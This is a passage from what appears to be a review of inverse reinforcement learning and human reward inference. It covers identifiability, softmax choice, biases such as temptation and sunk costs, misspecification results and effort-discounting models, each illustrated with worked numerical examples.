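An observer can learn much more from a softmax agent, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much utility the mistake loses. It gives up at B more often when going on is only slightly better. Knowing κ also fixes the scale, but two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is shaping, and the other arises when an action has several possible results. Suppose a machine gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. How often somebody pays to use it depends on the average of the two rewards, so rewards of 4 and 6 fit her choices as well as rewards of 1 and 9.

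An observer can infer more from a noisy agent than from a perfect one, but the extra information comes entirely from the assumption that the agent's errors follow the softmax rule. Skalse and colleagues point out that people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly softmax, and the ambiguity is much worse if an observer has to infer both how somebody chooses and what she wants.

Asking people questions can help when watching them doesn't. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who says which of two stretches of path is better, making softmax errors. Her answers determine the net reward for every possible step if the stretches can be as short as one step and she can compare a step with no step at all. For example, she might say whether she would rather walk from A to B or stay put, ignoring what comes afterwards. Comparing whole paths from the same starting point isn't enough, because shaping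 doesn't change the differences between their totals.

### Adding a second environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many numbers an observer still needs to determine the rewards after seeing only one environment. A three-by-three grid with four actions per square has 36 unknown rewards, one for each action in each square. The four choice probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the observer gets three independent numbers per square, or 27 in all. The observer therefore still needs nine more numbers, one for each square.

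The missing numbers are the values of being in each square. Whatever values V the observer picks, exactly one set of payments combines them with the observed behaviour:

r(s, a) = κ log p(a | s) + V(s) − γ × [the expected V of the next square]

Here p(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in square s. The agent in this theorem follows a version of the softmax rule that adds a separate bonus for varied behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such an agent as one that "seeks to diversify its possible actions".

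The underlying problem is that a choice depends both on an action's immediate utility and on what the action leads to. Observing people with different discount factors can separate the two, because they weigh them differently. Suppose two people with κ = 1 decide whether to set out from A to G, and neither can turn back at B. The first is patient, with γ = 1. She sets out 95% of the time whether the steps have utilities of −1 and 4 or 0 and 3, since both pairs add up to 3. The second has γ = 0.5, so he counts only half of the second step's utility. If the utilities are −1 and 4, setting out is worth 1 to him and he goes 73% of the time. If they are 0 and 3, it is worth 1.5 and he goes 82% of the time. Only one pair of utilities fits how often both people set out.

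Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. An observer can recover the reward up to an added constant from two agents that share it, or from one agent in two environments, if the discount factors or the transition probabilities differ enough. The constant doesn't affect behavior in their setting because the task never ends. The observer must also know κ, both discount factors, both sets of transition probabilities and the exact choice probabilities. If no reward fits both agents, at least one assumption is wrong.

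In practice, the two situations need to be quite different. The second step's payment is the difference between the two people's log odds, divided by the difference between their discount factors. With discount factors of 1 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the log odds shifts the payment by 0.2. If the second person had a discount factor of 0.9 instead, the same error would shift it by 1. Cao and colleagues warn about this kind of sensitivity. The observer would have to watch about 2,200 of the patient person's decisions just to estimate her log odds to within a standard error of 0.1. Few psychologists could collect that many choices from one person, or assume that her tastes stayed the same throughout.

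One environment can be enough if rewards depend only on where the agent is and not on its action, provided the environment has the right layout. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square every turn, so it always alternates between black and white. Adding a bonus to the black squares and subtracting a matching amount from the white ones would not change its best route. If the agent could also stand still, it would no longer have to alternate, and an observer could detect the bonus. However, rewards that depend only on location cannot include a separate cost for each action, so this approach partly assumes away the cost that the observer wanted to infer.

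An observer who can design the environments can resolve more of the ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity that makes no difference to behaviour, which it treats as superficial, from ambiguity that remains only because the observer has tried too few environments. It gives an algorithm that removes the second kind when the observer can build any environment. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Experimenters can sometimes come close to this freedom by rearranging a maze. For observers with less freedom, the paper gives a method for picking the most informative of the available environments.

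### When the cost is attention

Some costs can't be seen from the outside. A woman sorting bananas into ripe and unripe can look carefully at each one or barely glance at it, and an observer may see only her labels. Economists model this as rational inattention, in which a person chooses how much information to gather by weighing the better decisions it allows against the cost of getting it. The formula is still reward minus cost, but R is now the expected reward and C is the cost of attention.

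To infer such a cost, economists use revealed preference, a method that tests whether any utility function at all could explain somebody's choices. In its classic form, the economist knows the prices and the purchases and looks for contradictions among them. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents a version for costly attention, due to the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean. The observer sees the true state of each banana and the label it gets, in at least two environments with different rewards and the same cost of attention. The choices fit some combination of utility and attention cost exactly when they can satisfy two sets of inequalities:

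- No improving action switches: given what she evidently knew when she chose a label, no other label would have paid more.
- No improving attention cycles: in no environment would she have gained, after costs, by paying as much attention as she did in another.

Suppose half the bananas are ripe. A correct label is worth 1 to the woman on ordinary days, when she gets 60% right, and 4 on busy days, when she gets 90% right. Her labels are right more often than not, so she passes the first test. On ordinary days, extra attention would have raised her expected reward from 0.6 to 0.9, but she didn't give it, so its cost must be at least 0.3. On busy days, extra attention raised her expected reward from 2.4 to 3.6, so its cost must be at most 1.2. The method returns the whole range from 0.3 to 1.2 because every value in it fits the data equally well.

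If she had instead been more accurate on ordinary days, the cost of the extra attention would have had to be both at most 0.3 and at least 1.2, which is impossible, so the observer could reject the model. He could do so only because he knows what a correct label is worth to her on each kind of day. If he didn't, he could explain the result by supposing that she cares more about her work on ordinary days.

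Krishnamurthy acknowledges that the test loses its specificity when both utility and attention cost are unknown. Any behavior passes if the person is assumed to be indifferent to everything and to have no attention cost. He suggests requiring each inequality to hold by some margin, which rules out this trivial answer. But doubling every reward and cost also doubles the margins, so their size means little unless something else fixes the scale. Requiring a margin also doesn't rule out the possibility that the woman cares more on ordinary days.

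### What narrows the answers in practice

Varying the costs helps only if the cost in question varies. Moving the banana doesn't show what it costs the woman to get out of her chair, because she incurs that cost on every trip. Observing her when she is already standing might show it. If a banana is then 14 steps away, fetching it has a utility of 6 − 7 = −1 if bananas are worth 6 to her, and 8 − 7 = 1 if they are worth 8 and she has already incurred the cost of getting up. The observer still has to assume that she gains nothing by sitting down again, since a relief worth 2 would make the two cases look the same.

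Seeing refusals along the way is even more useful. If an agent can give up at every point and the observer knows that giving up always has a net reward of 0, shaping is no longer possible, because any nonzero potential would change that value. If κ is also known, the observer can work out the net reward of every step from how often a softmax agent gives up at each point. The infant experiments included a refusal for each goal, but only at the barrier. The taxi recordings included no refusals.

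Physical costs can also help when an observer can measure them. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people first account for costs that everyone shares and then attribute what is left to the individual. If two walkers reach the same hill and only one turns back, the hill's height can't explain the difference, so they must differ in strength or in how much they want to get to the other side. But to convert height and distance into units of reward, the observer has to assume something about how people experience effort.

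When observers can't separate reward from cost by watching someone's choices, they have to rely on prior knowledge. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe behaviour as multistable, like an image that can flip between two interpretations, and propose that prior expectations make people see actions as costly by default. It is an open question whether children learn these expectations by noticing what people have in common, or start by assuming that everyone is alike and discover the differences later.

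A prior can give the observer a reasonable guess, but not evidence. Suppose his priors are normal distributions, with mean 8 and standard deviation 2 for the banana's value to the woman, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for the cost of getting up. He then watches her until he is certain that the difference between the two is 6. His best estimates become 7.2 for the banana and 1.2 for getting up, each with a standard deviation of 0.9. Another million walks from the same chair wouldn't change these numbers. A second observer with a different prior could reach different estimates, and more such walks wouldn't bring the two observers into agreement.

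### Which errors matter in a new setting

Many of these ambiguities are harmless if the observer only wants to predict more of the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that in a fixed environment, the rewards that fit a perfect or softmax agent's behaviour are enough to find the best plan. If the environment changes, the observer may need the actual rewards. Cao and colleagues explain why by citing Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in people's past decisions can mislead a government that is about to change its policy, because people will adapt their decisions to the new policy.

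An error of scale doesn't affect predictions of one person's choices if the observer scales that person's rewards, costs and noise together. It matters when somebody adds or compares different people's rewards, for example to decide who should get the last banana. A wrong constant doesn't affect predictions about which goal a person will choose, but it can make predictions about whether they will choose any goal wrong. For example, a city that knows only how its taxi drivers pick routes can't work out how many would stay at home if fares fell.

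Confusing a reward with a fixed cost is harmless as long as the woman incurs that cost every time. But suppose a neighbour offers to bring her a banana in return for a favour that would cost her 7. If bananas are worth 8 to her and getting up costs 2, she should accept, since she no longer has to get up. If they are worth 6 and getting up is free, she should refuse. Similarly, suppose somebody refills the fruit machine so that it gives a banana nine times out of ten. A turn is now worth 5.8 on average if the rewards are 4 for an apple and 6 for a banana, but 8.2 if they are 1 and 9.

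Shaping is safe in a new environment if the observer reapplies the whole formula, but not if he copies a single number from the old one. Suppose ice forms between A and B, so that the first step fails four times out of five and leaves the agent at A. If each attempt costs 1 and the agent needs five on average, the trip is worth 4 − 5 = −1 and the agent should stay there. An observer who had concluded that the first step was free would value the trip at 3 and expect the agent to go. With the potential of 1 at B, only a successful step is free and a failed one still costs 1, but the observer would have missed this because he had never seen a step fail.

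Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind. If net reward can depend on where an action leads, an observer who knows only how the agent behaves in one environment can't put any limit on the average net reward of an action whose transition probabilities have changed. The result doesn't apply to a model in which net reward depends only on the current state and action. But such a model would still get the icy step wrong, because a first step with no cost and one with a cost both fit everything the agent did before the ice.

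## What goes wrong when the agent is ignorant or makes mistakes?

A man promises to help his sister carry a sofa upstairs at five o'clock. He allows 15 minutes for a drive that takes 40, and when he arrives she and a neighbour have already moved it. He probably wanted to help and planned badly, since a man who didn't care would have stayed at home to avoid the drive. But if his sister assumes that he chose the best plan for getting what he wanted, she has to conclude that he didn't much want to help.

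Suppose helping was worth 6 to him, the drive cost 2, and he thought he had a 90% chance of arriving in time. The expected utility of setting off was 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, but its actual utility was −2. He based his choice on the expected utility, so his sister can't work out how much he wanted to help unless she knows or can guess what he believed about the drive.

### Finding out what you like

People can also be wrong about their own tastes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that agents have to act on the rewards and costs they expect, so an observer should trust a choice less as evidence of an agent's tastes if she has never tried what she chose.

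Suppose two fruits are each worth either 1 or 7 to any person, with equal probability, and each person chooses one to eat. A newcomer who has tasted neither expects 4 from each, and half the time she gets a 1. Someone who knows both fruits gets a 1 only if she dislikes both, which happens a quarter of the time. If one of them says "yuck" and the other says "yum", the odds are 3 to 1 that the newcomer said "yuck".

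Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, tested whether four- and five-year-olds understand that ignorant agents may choose things they turn out to dislike, with 16 children in each condition. Two puppets picked the same unfamiliar fruit, but only one of them had tasted it before. The experimenter said that one puppet had then said "yum" and the other "yuck", and all 16 children thought the ignorant puppet had said "yuck". When other children were told which puppet said "yuck" and asked which had been ignorant, 12 of 16 got it right, and a repeat gave the same result. Children also connected ignorance with changes of mind. Fifteen of 16 thought the ignorant puppet was the one that had switched fruits, and 13 of 16 inferred ignorance from a switch. An observer who assumed that every choice showed a settled preference would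 have had to guess, because both puppets had chosen the same fruit.

Three further experiments were about costs. In one, both puppets chose a tomato over some corn, but the tomato was at the top of a tall staircase, and only one puppet had looked behind the doors and seen the stairs. Fourteen of 16 children said that this puppet really liked tomatoes, since it alone had knowingly accepted the climb. In a control version, the stairs led to the corn, and 9 of 16 picked the puppet that had looked. The difference between the two versions was not statistically reliable (p = 0.11), and neither were the differences in the other two experiments. Pooling all three gives 41 of 48 children in the main versions and 27 of 48 in the controls, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01).

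Children might have used a simpler rule, that ignorant people get things wrong, which would explain all the results with fruit. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue against this using the control version with the corn. A child following the rule would think the ignorant puppet wrongly expected the tomato to be hard to get, and so must love tomatoes. Instead, the children split almost evenly. But adults who judged the same control did choose the ignorant puppet, reasonably, because the other puppet might have taken the tomato just to avoid the stairs. Careful reasoning about utility therefore gives the same answer here as the simple rule, and the children did not give it. The researchers' statistical comparison favours expected utility by at least 12 to 1, but the case against the simple rule would be stronger with a test where the two predict different answers.

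### Temptation and false beliefs

People can know exactly what they like and still not act on it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model of inverse planning for agents that have false beliefs or give in to temptation.

They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 100/31 ≈ $3.23 and 110/32 ≈ $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one, but once the 30 days have passed she prefers the $100. An agent with the constant discount factor γ of the Bellman equation never reverses her preference like this.

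In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a donut shop, and she ends up eating donuts. Each place gives her one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose donuts bring 5 and then −2, and the café brings 1 and then 5. With k = 1, and ignoring the cost of walking, the two places are worth this much to her:

| | Donut shop | Vegetarian café |
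|---|---|---|
| Total reward, undiscounted | 3 | 6 |
| At the start, 6 and 8 steps away | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Near the donut shop, 1 and 3 steps away | 1.83 | 1.25 |

Economists would call Alice naive because she expects her later self to weigh the two places as she does now. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she foresees her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop.

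To allow for false beliefs, Evans and colleagues give the agent a probability for each way the world might be, such as a noodle shop being open. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as she looks around and maximises expected utility under them, whether or not they are accurate. The observer then jointly infers her utilities, beliefs, impatience and choice noise, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or neither.

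Alice's route is hard to explain if she planned well, because it was a poor one whether she wanted donuts or the café. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. Under the model, she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the donut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may also have made her detour to go there, not knowing it was closed.

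Evans and colleagues' model differs most sharply from standard methods when an agent eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because she took the long way round to get there. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% said she preferred the café. That near-even split hardly shows that people favour the café, but if they had only counted visits, most should have said donuts.

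People do think of temptation when they explain such trips. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. When people hadn't seen any earlier choices and wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

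All these experiments compare the model with human judgments, not with what people actually wanted. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard. They use the example of a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit to show that accurate prediction is not enough. A model in which he values smoking will predict his next cigarette very well. The same problem arises with long projects. If an amateur rower trains at dawn all year for a single race, a model in which she just enjoys cold mornings will be right nearly every day, so scoring models by their predictions gives little reason to reject it.

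### Costs already paid

A person who subtracts cost from reward should consider only the costs still ahead, because nothing she does can recover the others. Yet many people would drive through a snowstorm to a concert if they had paid for the ticket, and stay at home if the ticket had been free. Economists call this sunk-cost bias. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, model it together with present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the cost of whatever comes next. Their agent carries on when

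R + λ × (cost already paid) ≥ b × (cost of the next step) + (cost of later steps)

An unbiased agent has λ = 0 and b = 1. When λ is above zero, the reward seems to grow with every cost the agent incurs.

Their example is a health club whose yoga class is worth 19 to a new member and takes an effort of 10. A basic membership costs 1, plus a fee of 2 for the class. A deluxe membership costs 4, and the class is then free. With b = 2 and λ = 1/2, the two memberships compare as follows:

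| | Basic | Deluxe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of joining | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of then taking the class | 12 | 10 |
| Actual utility of joining and going | 6 | 5 |
| Perceived reward after joining | 19.5 | 21 |
| Perceived cost of the class after joining | 24 | 20 |
| Does she go? | No | Yes |

A naive member buys the basic membership because it seems cheaper overall, and never goes. A sophisticated member buys the deluxe membership because she knows she will hate to waste the money. If present bias were her only bias, she would foresee that she wouldn't go whichever membership she bought, and would buy neither.

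Both women value one class at 19 and have no interest in the rest, but an observer who assumed optimal planning would misjudge them. Buying the basic membership implies that the class is worth at least 13, and then not going implies that it is worth less than 12, so he would have to treat one of these choices as noise. He might assume that the other woman bought the deluxe membership because she wants to take other classes too.

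Sunk costs also undermine the rule that a reward must be at least as large as the cost somebody accepts for it. If a woman with λ = 1/2 has already spent 10 on a goal worth 6, it now seems worth 11 to her, and she may go on to spend far more than it is worth. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for agents naive about both biases, the total can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Agents that foresee both biases do much better, and fall short of the best possible utility by at most b − 1 times the cost of the best plan. (This bias inflates the reward only while the agent decides whether to continue. Effort may also make people value the outcome itself more, which is a separate effect.)

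### Recognising a goal from a failed plan

People also misspell words they know and lock themselves out because they forgot their keys. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an observer who expects such failures. The agent in the model may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. It plans only a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again, and it sometimes takes an action it didn't intend. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the original goal.

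In the first of two experiments, 18 adults watched 16 animations of an agent looking for one of three coloured gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. The animations paused at intervals so that participants could choose the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the goal. In one animation, the agent wanted the red gem but used a key on the first door without collecting the others it would need, and got stuck at the second. Participants recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The usual softmax model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without keys.

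In the second experiment, 27 adults watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the agent stacked "paer", participants correctly thought it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than those of the softmax model and of versions that left out one kind of mistake. Alanqary and colleagues fitted the models to the same judgments they used to compute these correlations, but the full model still did better under most settings. Simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes were unintended actions. The softmax model also did well on the blocks when a bad plan added only a move or two, because a small planning error looks much like an unintended action and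 softmax noise can account for it.

### Can behaviour show which acts are mistakes?

In each of these models, the observer knows in advance what kinds of mistake to expect. An observer without this knowledge would have to infer both what the agent wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour isn't enough to infer both, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations.

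They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, including all her biases. They also assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose that a woman always fetches a banana if it is less than ten steps away. At least four strange accounts fit everything she does:

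| Planner | Reward | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wants to take exactly the steps she takes |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She always does the thing she likes least |
| Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
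| The reverse of her real planner | The reverse of her real rewards | She hates bananas and reliably ends up with them |

Scientists often deal with such a surplus of theories by preferring the simplest, which is the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any account that fits the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and the first three accounts in the table contain hardly anything else, so they are about as short as an account can be. The fourth needs only two minus signs more than the true one. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any account could be short.)

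A believable account is probably longer, because it has to say how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. That a believable account is longer is only their conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. Even if they are wrong, the reversed account is still about as simple as the true one.

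Seeing the agent in enough environments often resolves the ambiguities that remain with a perfect planner, but it can't resolve this one, because each account in the table predicts the same behaviour everywhere. A machine that acted on one of these reward functions couldn't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them about planning and reward would let an observer infer the rest from data.

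Very modest assumptions rule out the accounts in the table. If people get what they want more often than not, the woman doesn't hate bananas, and she doesn't always do what she likes least. The first account fails if rewards attach to things like bananas rather than to each step, and the third fails if people would act differently with different rewards. But we can't tell from these assumptions whether the smoker values smoking or is addicted to it, or whether Alice gave in to temptation or just felt like a change. To choose between plausible explanations, an observer needs more detailed knowledge of how people go wrong.

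### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred rewards become less accurate as the model does. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), when the observer knew what kind of irrationality to expect, irrational behaviour sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. Treating every agent as a softmax chooser hurt the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, an agent that looks only four steps ahead may settle for a small reward nearby because it doesn't notice a larger one further off. An observer who assumes the agent is a softmax chooser would conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

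An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she has no real chance to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that she values flashy packaging. At worst, her choice has the lowest true reward of all the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot becomes more confident in the opposite of what she wants.

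Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering, the inferred reward can be badly wrong however closely the assumed model matches the person's real choice probabilities. But this requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which would be a strange coincidence.

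The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the real and assumed choice probabilities)

The constant c is larger when choices respond more clearly to rewards. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, which reduces the limit on a typical error by about 30%. In Hong and colleagues' tests on grids and a simulated Moon landing, some with human players, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

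This limit holds only under a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action has become less likely as some reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues find that many natural biases meet the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it. A sophisticated agent like Beth can violate it too. Suppose the only donut shop is on the short route to the café. If she hardly likes donuts, she takes the short route. If she likes them somewhat more, she takes the detour to avoid temptation, and if she likes them enough to want them from the start, she takes the short route again. So even with ordinary self-control, better models may not steadily lead to better inferences.

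Other theorists are less optimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far an agent's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferences fail. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild departures can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

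Part of the disagreement is about how to measure error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues against such distances because two reward functions can be far apart and mean nearly the same thing, or close together and mean very different things. Doubling all of a woman's rewards and costs changes the numbers a lot without changing which plan is best for her. Changing the net reward of fetching a banana from 0.1 to −0.1 hardly changes the numbers, but it means she should stay in her chair. A small squared error therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine acting on the inferred reward would do what she wants.

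*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for a narrower class of mistakes. If a softmax agent whose rewards differ slightly from the person's would behave exactly as the person does in every environment, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour. This covers someone who is slightly confused about a task's aim or acts more randomly than the observer assumes. It probably doesn't cover Alice, who heads for the café as if she preferred it but then eats donuts as if she preferred them.

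Observers might avoid some of these errors by learning people's biases from data. According to Hong and colleagues, a 2019 attempt to learn general biases from behaviour across similar tasks showed that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. Newer methods build in more structure. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for attention. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with human feedback to AI systems, lets the assumed reliability of a judgment vary with the response being judged.

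*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time. Someone still learning which fruits she likes will make early choices she wouldn't repeat later, and an observer who weighted all her choices equally would mistake fruits she was only trying out for fruits she liked.

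## Do people really subtract cost from reward when they choose?

A person can know all the facts, make no mistakes and still combine reward and cost without subtracting one from the other. For example, she might value a reward 10% less for every flight of stairs she has to climb to get it. An observer who assumed that she subtracts would misjudge her values, no matter how many of her choices he saw. To find out how people choose, researchers offer them rewards for doing work and see which offers they accept.

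### Theories that subtract

ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that the psychologist John R. Anderson introduced, represents skills as rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". When several rules apply at once, the model has to pick one. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, explain that older versions picked the rule with the highest value of

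U = PG − C

Here P is the share of the rule's past uses that ended in success, G is the value of the goal, and C is the average time between picking the rule and finding out whether it worked. Both G and C are in seconds, and G is usually 20. Suppose a student can do a sum in her head, which takes 2 seconds and works 60% of the time, or on paper, which takes 6 seconds and works 90% of the time. With G at 20, the utility is 12 − 2 = 10 for doing it in her head and 18 − 6 = 12 for using paper, so she uses paper. If the answer mattered half as much to her, G would be 10, the utilities would be 4 and 3, and she would do the sum in her head.

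Newer versions of ACT-R learn utilities from experience, but they still subtract time from reward. When the model reaches a goal, each rule that helped receives the reward minus the time since the model picked it, and the rule's utility moves part of the way towards that amount. With repeated use, the utility settles near the average reward minus the average delay.

In 2013, Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed a similar theory of mental effort, called the expected value of control. According to this theory, people concentrate as hard as they find worthwhile, given what success would bring and how costly they find concentrating. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* gives a version of the formula:

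U(f) = V₁ × P(f) + V₂ × (1 − P(f)) − ηf

A person who puts in effort f expects to answer correctly with probability P(f). A correct answer is worth V₁ to her and a wrong one V₂, and each unit of effort costs η. Suppose her chance of being right is 0.5 with no effort, 0.8 with one unit and 0.9 with two. A correct answer is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a unit of effort costs 2. Her utility, which is her expected reward minus the cost of her effort, is then 5, 6 or 5, so she should put in one unit. If a correct answer is worth 30 instead, her utility is 15, 22 or 23, so she should put in two. Other versions of the model use a different cost function. In *Dissociable neural mechanisms track evidence accumulation for selection of attention versus action*, for example, the cost rises exponentially with effort.

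### The alternatives

Researchers who study effort discounting, the loss of an outcome's value to a chooser as the effort needed to get it rises, have borrowed many of their formulas from work on how people value delayed rewards. The table gives the main ones, where E is the amount of effort and k and s are numbers that the researchers fit to each person's choices:

| Formula | Value of reward R after effort E | Effect of adding more effort |
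|---|---|---|
| Linear | R − kE | Always removes the same amount |
| Parabolic | R − kE² | Removes more when effort is already high |
| Power | R − kEˢ | Depends on s |
| Hyperbolic | R/(1 + kE) | Removes less when effort is already high |
| Exponential | R × exp(−kE) | Always removes the same percentage |
| Sigmoid | R × S(E), where S falls from 1 towards 0 | Removes little at first, then a lot, then little again |

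The linear, parabolic and power formulas subtract a cost from the reward, while the others multiply the reward by a number between 0 and 1. The formulas differ both in how cost grows with effort and in how it combines with reward, and an experiment can determine one without determining the other.

Reza Shadmehr and colleagues, who study movement, use a formula that subtracts and then divides by the time T that the action takes:

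rate of return = (R − C)/T

Maximising the rate of return (reward minus effort, divided by time) can explain why people move faster towards things they value more. Suppose that reaching for something in T seconds takes an effort of 8/T. A person who maximised only reward minus effort, with no penalty for time, should move as slowly as possible, whatever the reward. To maximise the rate of return on a reward of R, she should take 16/R seconds, which is four seconds for a reward of 4 and two seconds for a reward of 8. *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control* takes a similar approach, in which both reward and effort count for less the longer the movement takes.

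The rate formula can also reverse a choice. Suppose one task gives a reward of 10 for an effort of 4 and takes six seconds, while another gives 5 for an effort of 1 and takes two. Subtracting effort from reward gives 6 and 4, which favors the longer task. But the rates are 1 and 2 per second, so the shorter task is better if the person can repeat it, since doing it three times gives a net 12 in the same six seconds. Subtraction gives the same ranking if she also counts each second as a cost of 2, the most she could gain per second. The longer task then has a utility of −6 and the shorter one 0. So the rate formula mainly adds a cost for time, which depends on what else the person could be doing.

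### Why one comparison isn't enough

Suppose somebody is indifferent between $10 for climbing some stairs and $7 for doing nothing. If she subtracts, the climb costs her $3, and $20 with the climb should be worth $17 to her. If she multiplies, the climb reduces any reward to 70% of its value, and $20 with the climb should be worth $14. An experimenter could apparently find out which she does by offering her a choice between $20 for the climb and $15 for doing nothing.

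If she takes the $15, though, she may still be subtracting. The prediction of $17 assumes that $20 is worth exactly twice as much to her as $10, and most people get less from each extra dollar as the total rises. If value grows with the logarithm of the money, subtraction predicts the same answer as the multiplier, because

log(0.7 × 20) = log 20 − log(10/7)

The table shows what subtraction predicts under different assumptions about money:

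| Value of money grows with | Cost of the climb | Payment without the climb that equals $20 with it |
|---|---|---|
| The amount | 3 | $17.00 |
| Its square root | 0.52 | $15.65 |
| Its natural logarithm | 0.36 | $14.00 |

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show whether a person subtracts the cost of effort or multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on effort. Whenever multiplication explains how someone ranks combinations of positive rewards and effort, taking logarithms gives a subtraction that explains the ranking equally well. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs other evidence about how much the person values money, such as their choices among gambles.

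How often she picks each option could also help, but only if the experimenter knows how her errors arise. Suppose she multiplies a reward by 0.7 if it requires the climb, and chooses by the softmax rule with κ = 1. She values $10 with the climb at 7 and $6 without it at 6, so she takes the climb 73% of the time. If the rewards are $20 and $12, the values are 14 and 12, and she takes the climb 88% of the time. If the noise instead applied to the logarithms of these values, she would take the climb equally often in both cases.

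### What people refuse

Refusals are more informative. A reward multiplied by 0.7, or even by 0.001, is still worth more than nothing, so someone who multiplies should do any amount of work for any reward if the alternative is to do nothing and get nothing. Noise might make her refuse sometimes, but less than half the time. Someone who subtracts will refuse whenever the cost is greater than the reward.

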